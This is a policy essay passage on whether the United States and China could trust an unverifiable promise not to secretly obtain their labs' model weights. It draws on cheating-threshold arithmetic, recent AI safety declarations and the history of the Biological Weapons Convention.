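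Suppose a state gains *G* if the other side keeps the agreement and loses *L* if the other side secretly uses a forbidden copy. Signing is worthwhile only if the state thinks the chance of cheating is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are both 10, that chance must be below 50 percent.

Unequal legal systems could prevent a deal even between countries with equally good labs. The United States might see a 60 percent chance that China would cheat, because no Chinese lab is known to have refused its government, while China might see a 40 percent chance that the United States would cheat. China would then sign and the United States would refuse.

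If American labs were far ahead, the positions could reverse. Suppose China would lose 30 if the US government secretly used the best American model, while the United States would lose only 5 if the Chinese government secretly used the best Chinese one. The United States could tolerate a 67 percent chance of cheating and would sign, but China could tolerate only 25 percent and would refuse. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state with weaker labs might reject an agreement even if it trusted the other side's legal system more than its own.

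Labs' public statements can raise suspicion even if neither government does anything secret. The Cairo Review argues that when American labs say that their models could cause a catastrophe and that the United States must stay ahead of China, Beijing has reason to see them as part of a national security project. Both governments may then form closer ties with their labs. A narrower agreement, such as one covering only a few dangerous uses, might be easier to accept because each side would have less to lose.

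### What existing agreements say about weights

Some international commitments already cover weight security, but their purpose is to protect labs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Under the G7's voluntary code of conduct of October 2023, developers should also secure their weights. A lab that gave its own government a copy wouldn't clearly break either commitment.

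The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 contains no promise to secure weights and doesn't restrict governments' access to models. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions weights only when discussing the benefits of "open-weight development", which means developing models whose weights anyone can download.

Several of the Call's provisions would also not cover a copy held by a government. Developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", but a copy on a ministry's computers would be outside their control. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels, but an employee who wanted to report the government would presumably have to use a channel run by that same government. The Dutch text calls for urgent results on "verification" but creates no inspectors, and the word is missing from the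 same passage in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The Canadian text lists six states and ten companies as signatories and remains open to others. The Dutch list of 10 November has nine companies and nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States or China, so the Call doesn't bind the two governments whose access matters most. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting but that his government didn't sign.

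### Is an unverifiable promise worth making?

States have signed important agreements that they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspection system. Harack and colleagues explain that the great powers accepted this partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They considered germ weapons less useful in war than chemical or nuclear weapons. By contrast, negotiators took decades to agree on a chemical weapons ban because states would not accept one until they had worked out how to verify it.

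The Soviet Union signed the germ weapons ban and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Keeping a secret copy of a model could involve only a handful of people, so a state might wait even longer for a defector.

This history suggests that an unverifiable promise on weights could still be of some use. Because the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, its programme was a breach as well as a threat, and Britain and the United States could press Moscow to end it. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A promise on weights would likewise give officials a reason to refuse an order to obtain a copy, and allies a reason to impose penalties if a copy were discovered. It might also deter a government that saw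 only a small benefit in having a copy.

An honest state could put itself at risk by acting as if the promise were true. It might delay its own models, spend less on cyber defence or share safety research that also helps the other side build stronger systems. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention banning them existed, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that held back its best AI models might have no comparable substitute.

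A state can most safely rely on a promise it cannot verify when it could withstand the other side breaking it. The United States and China, for example, could each promise not to take their own labs' weights, while still preparing their networks for an attack that uses the other's best unreleased model.
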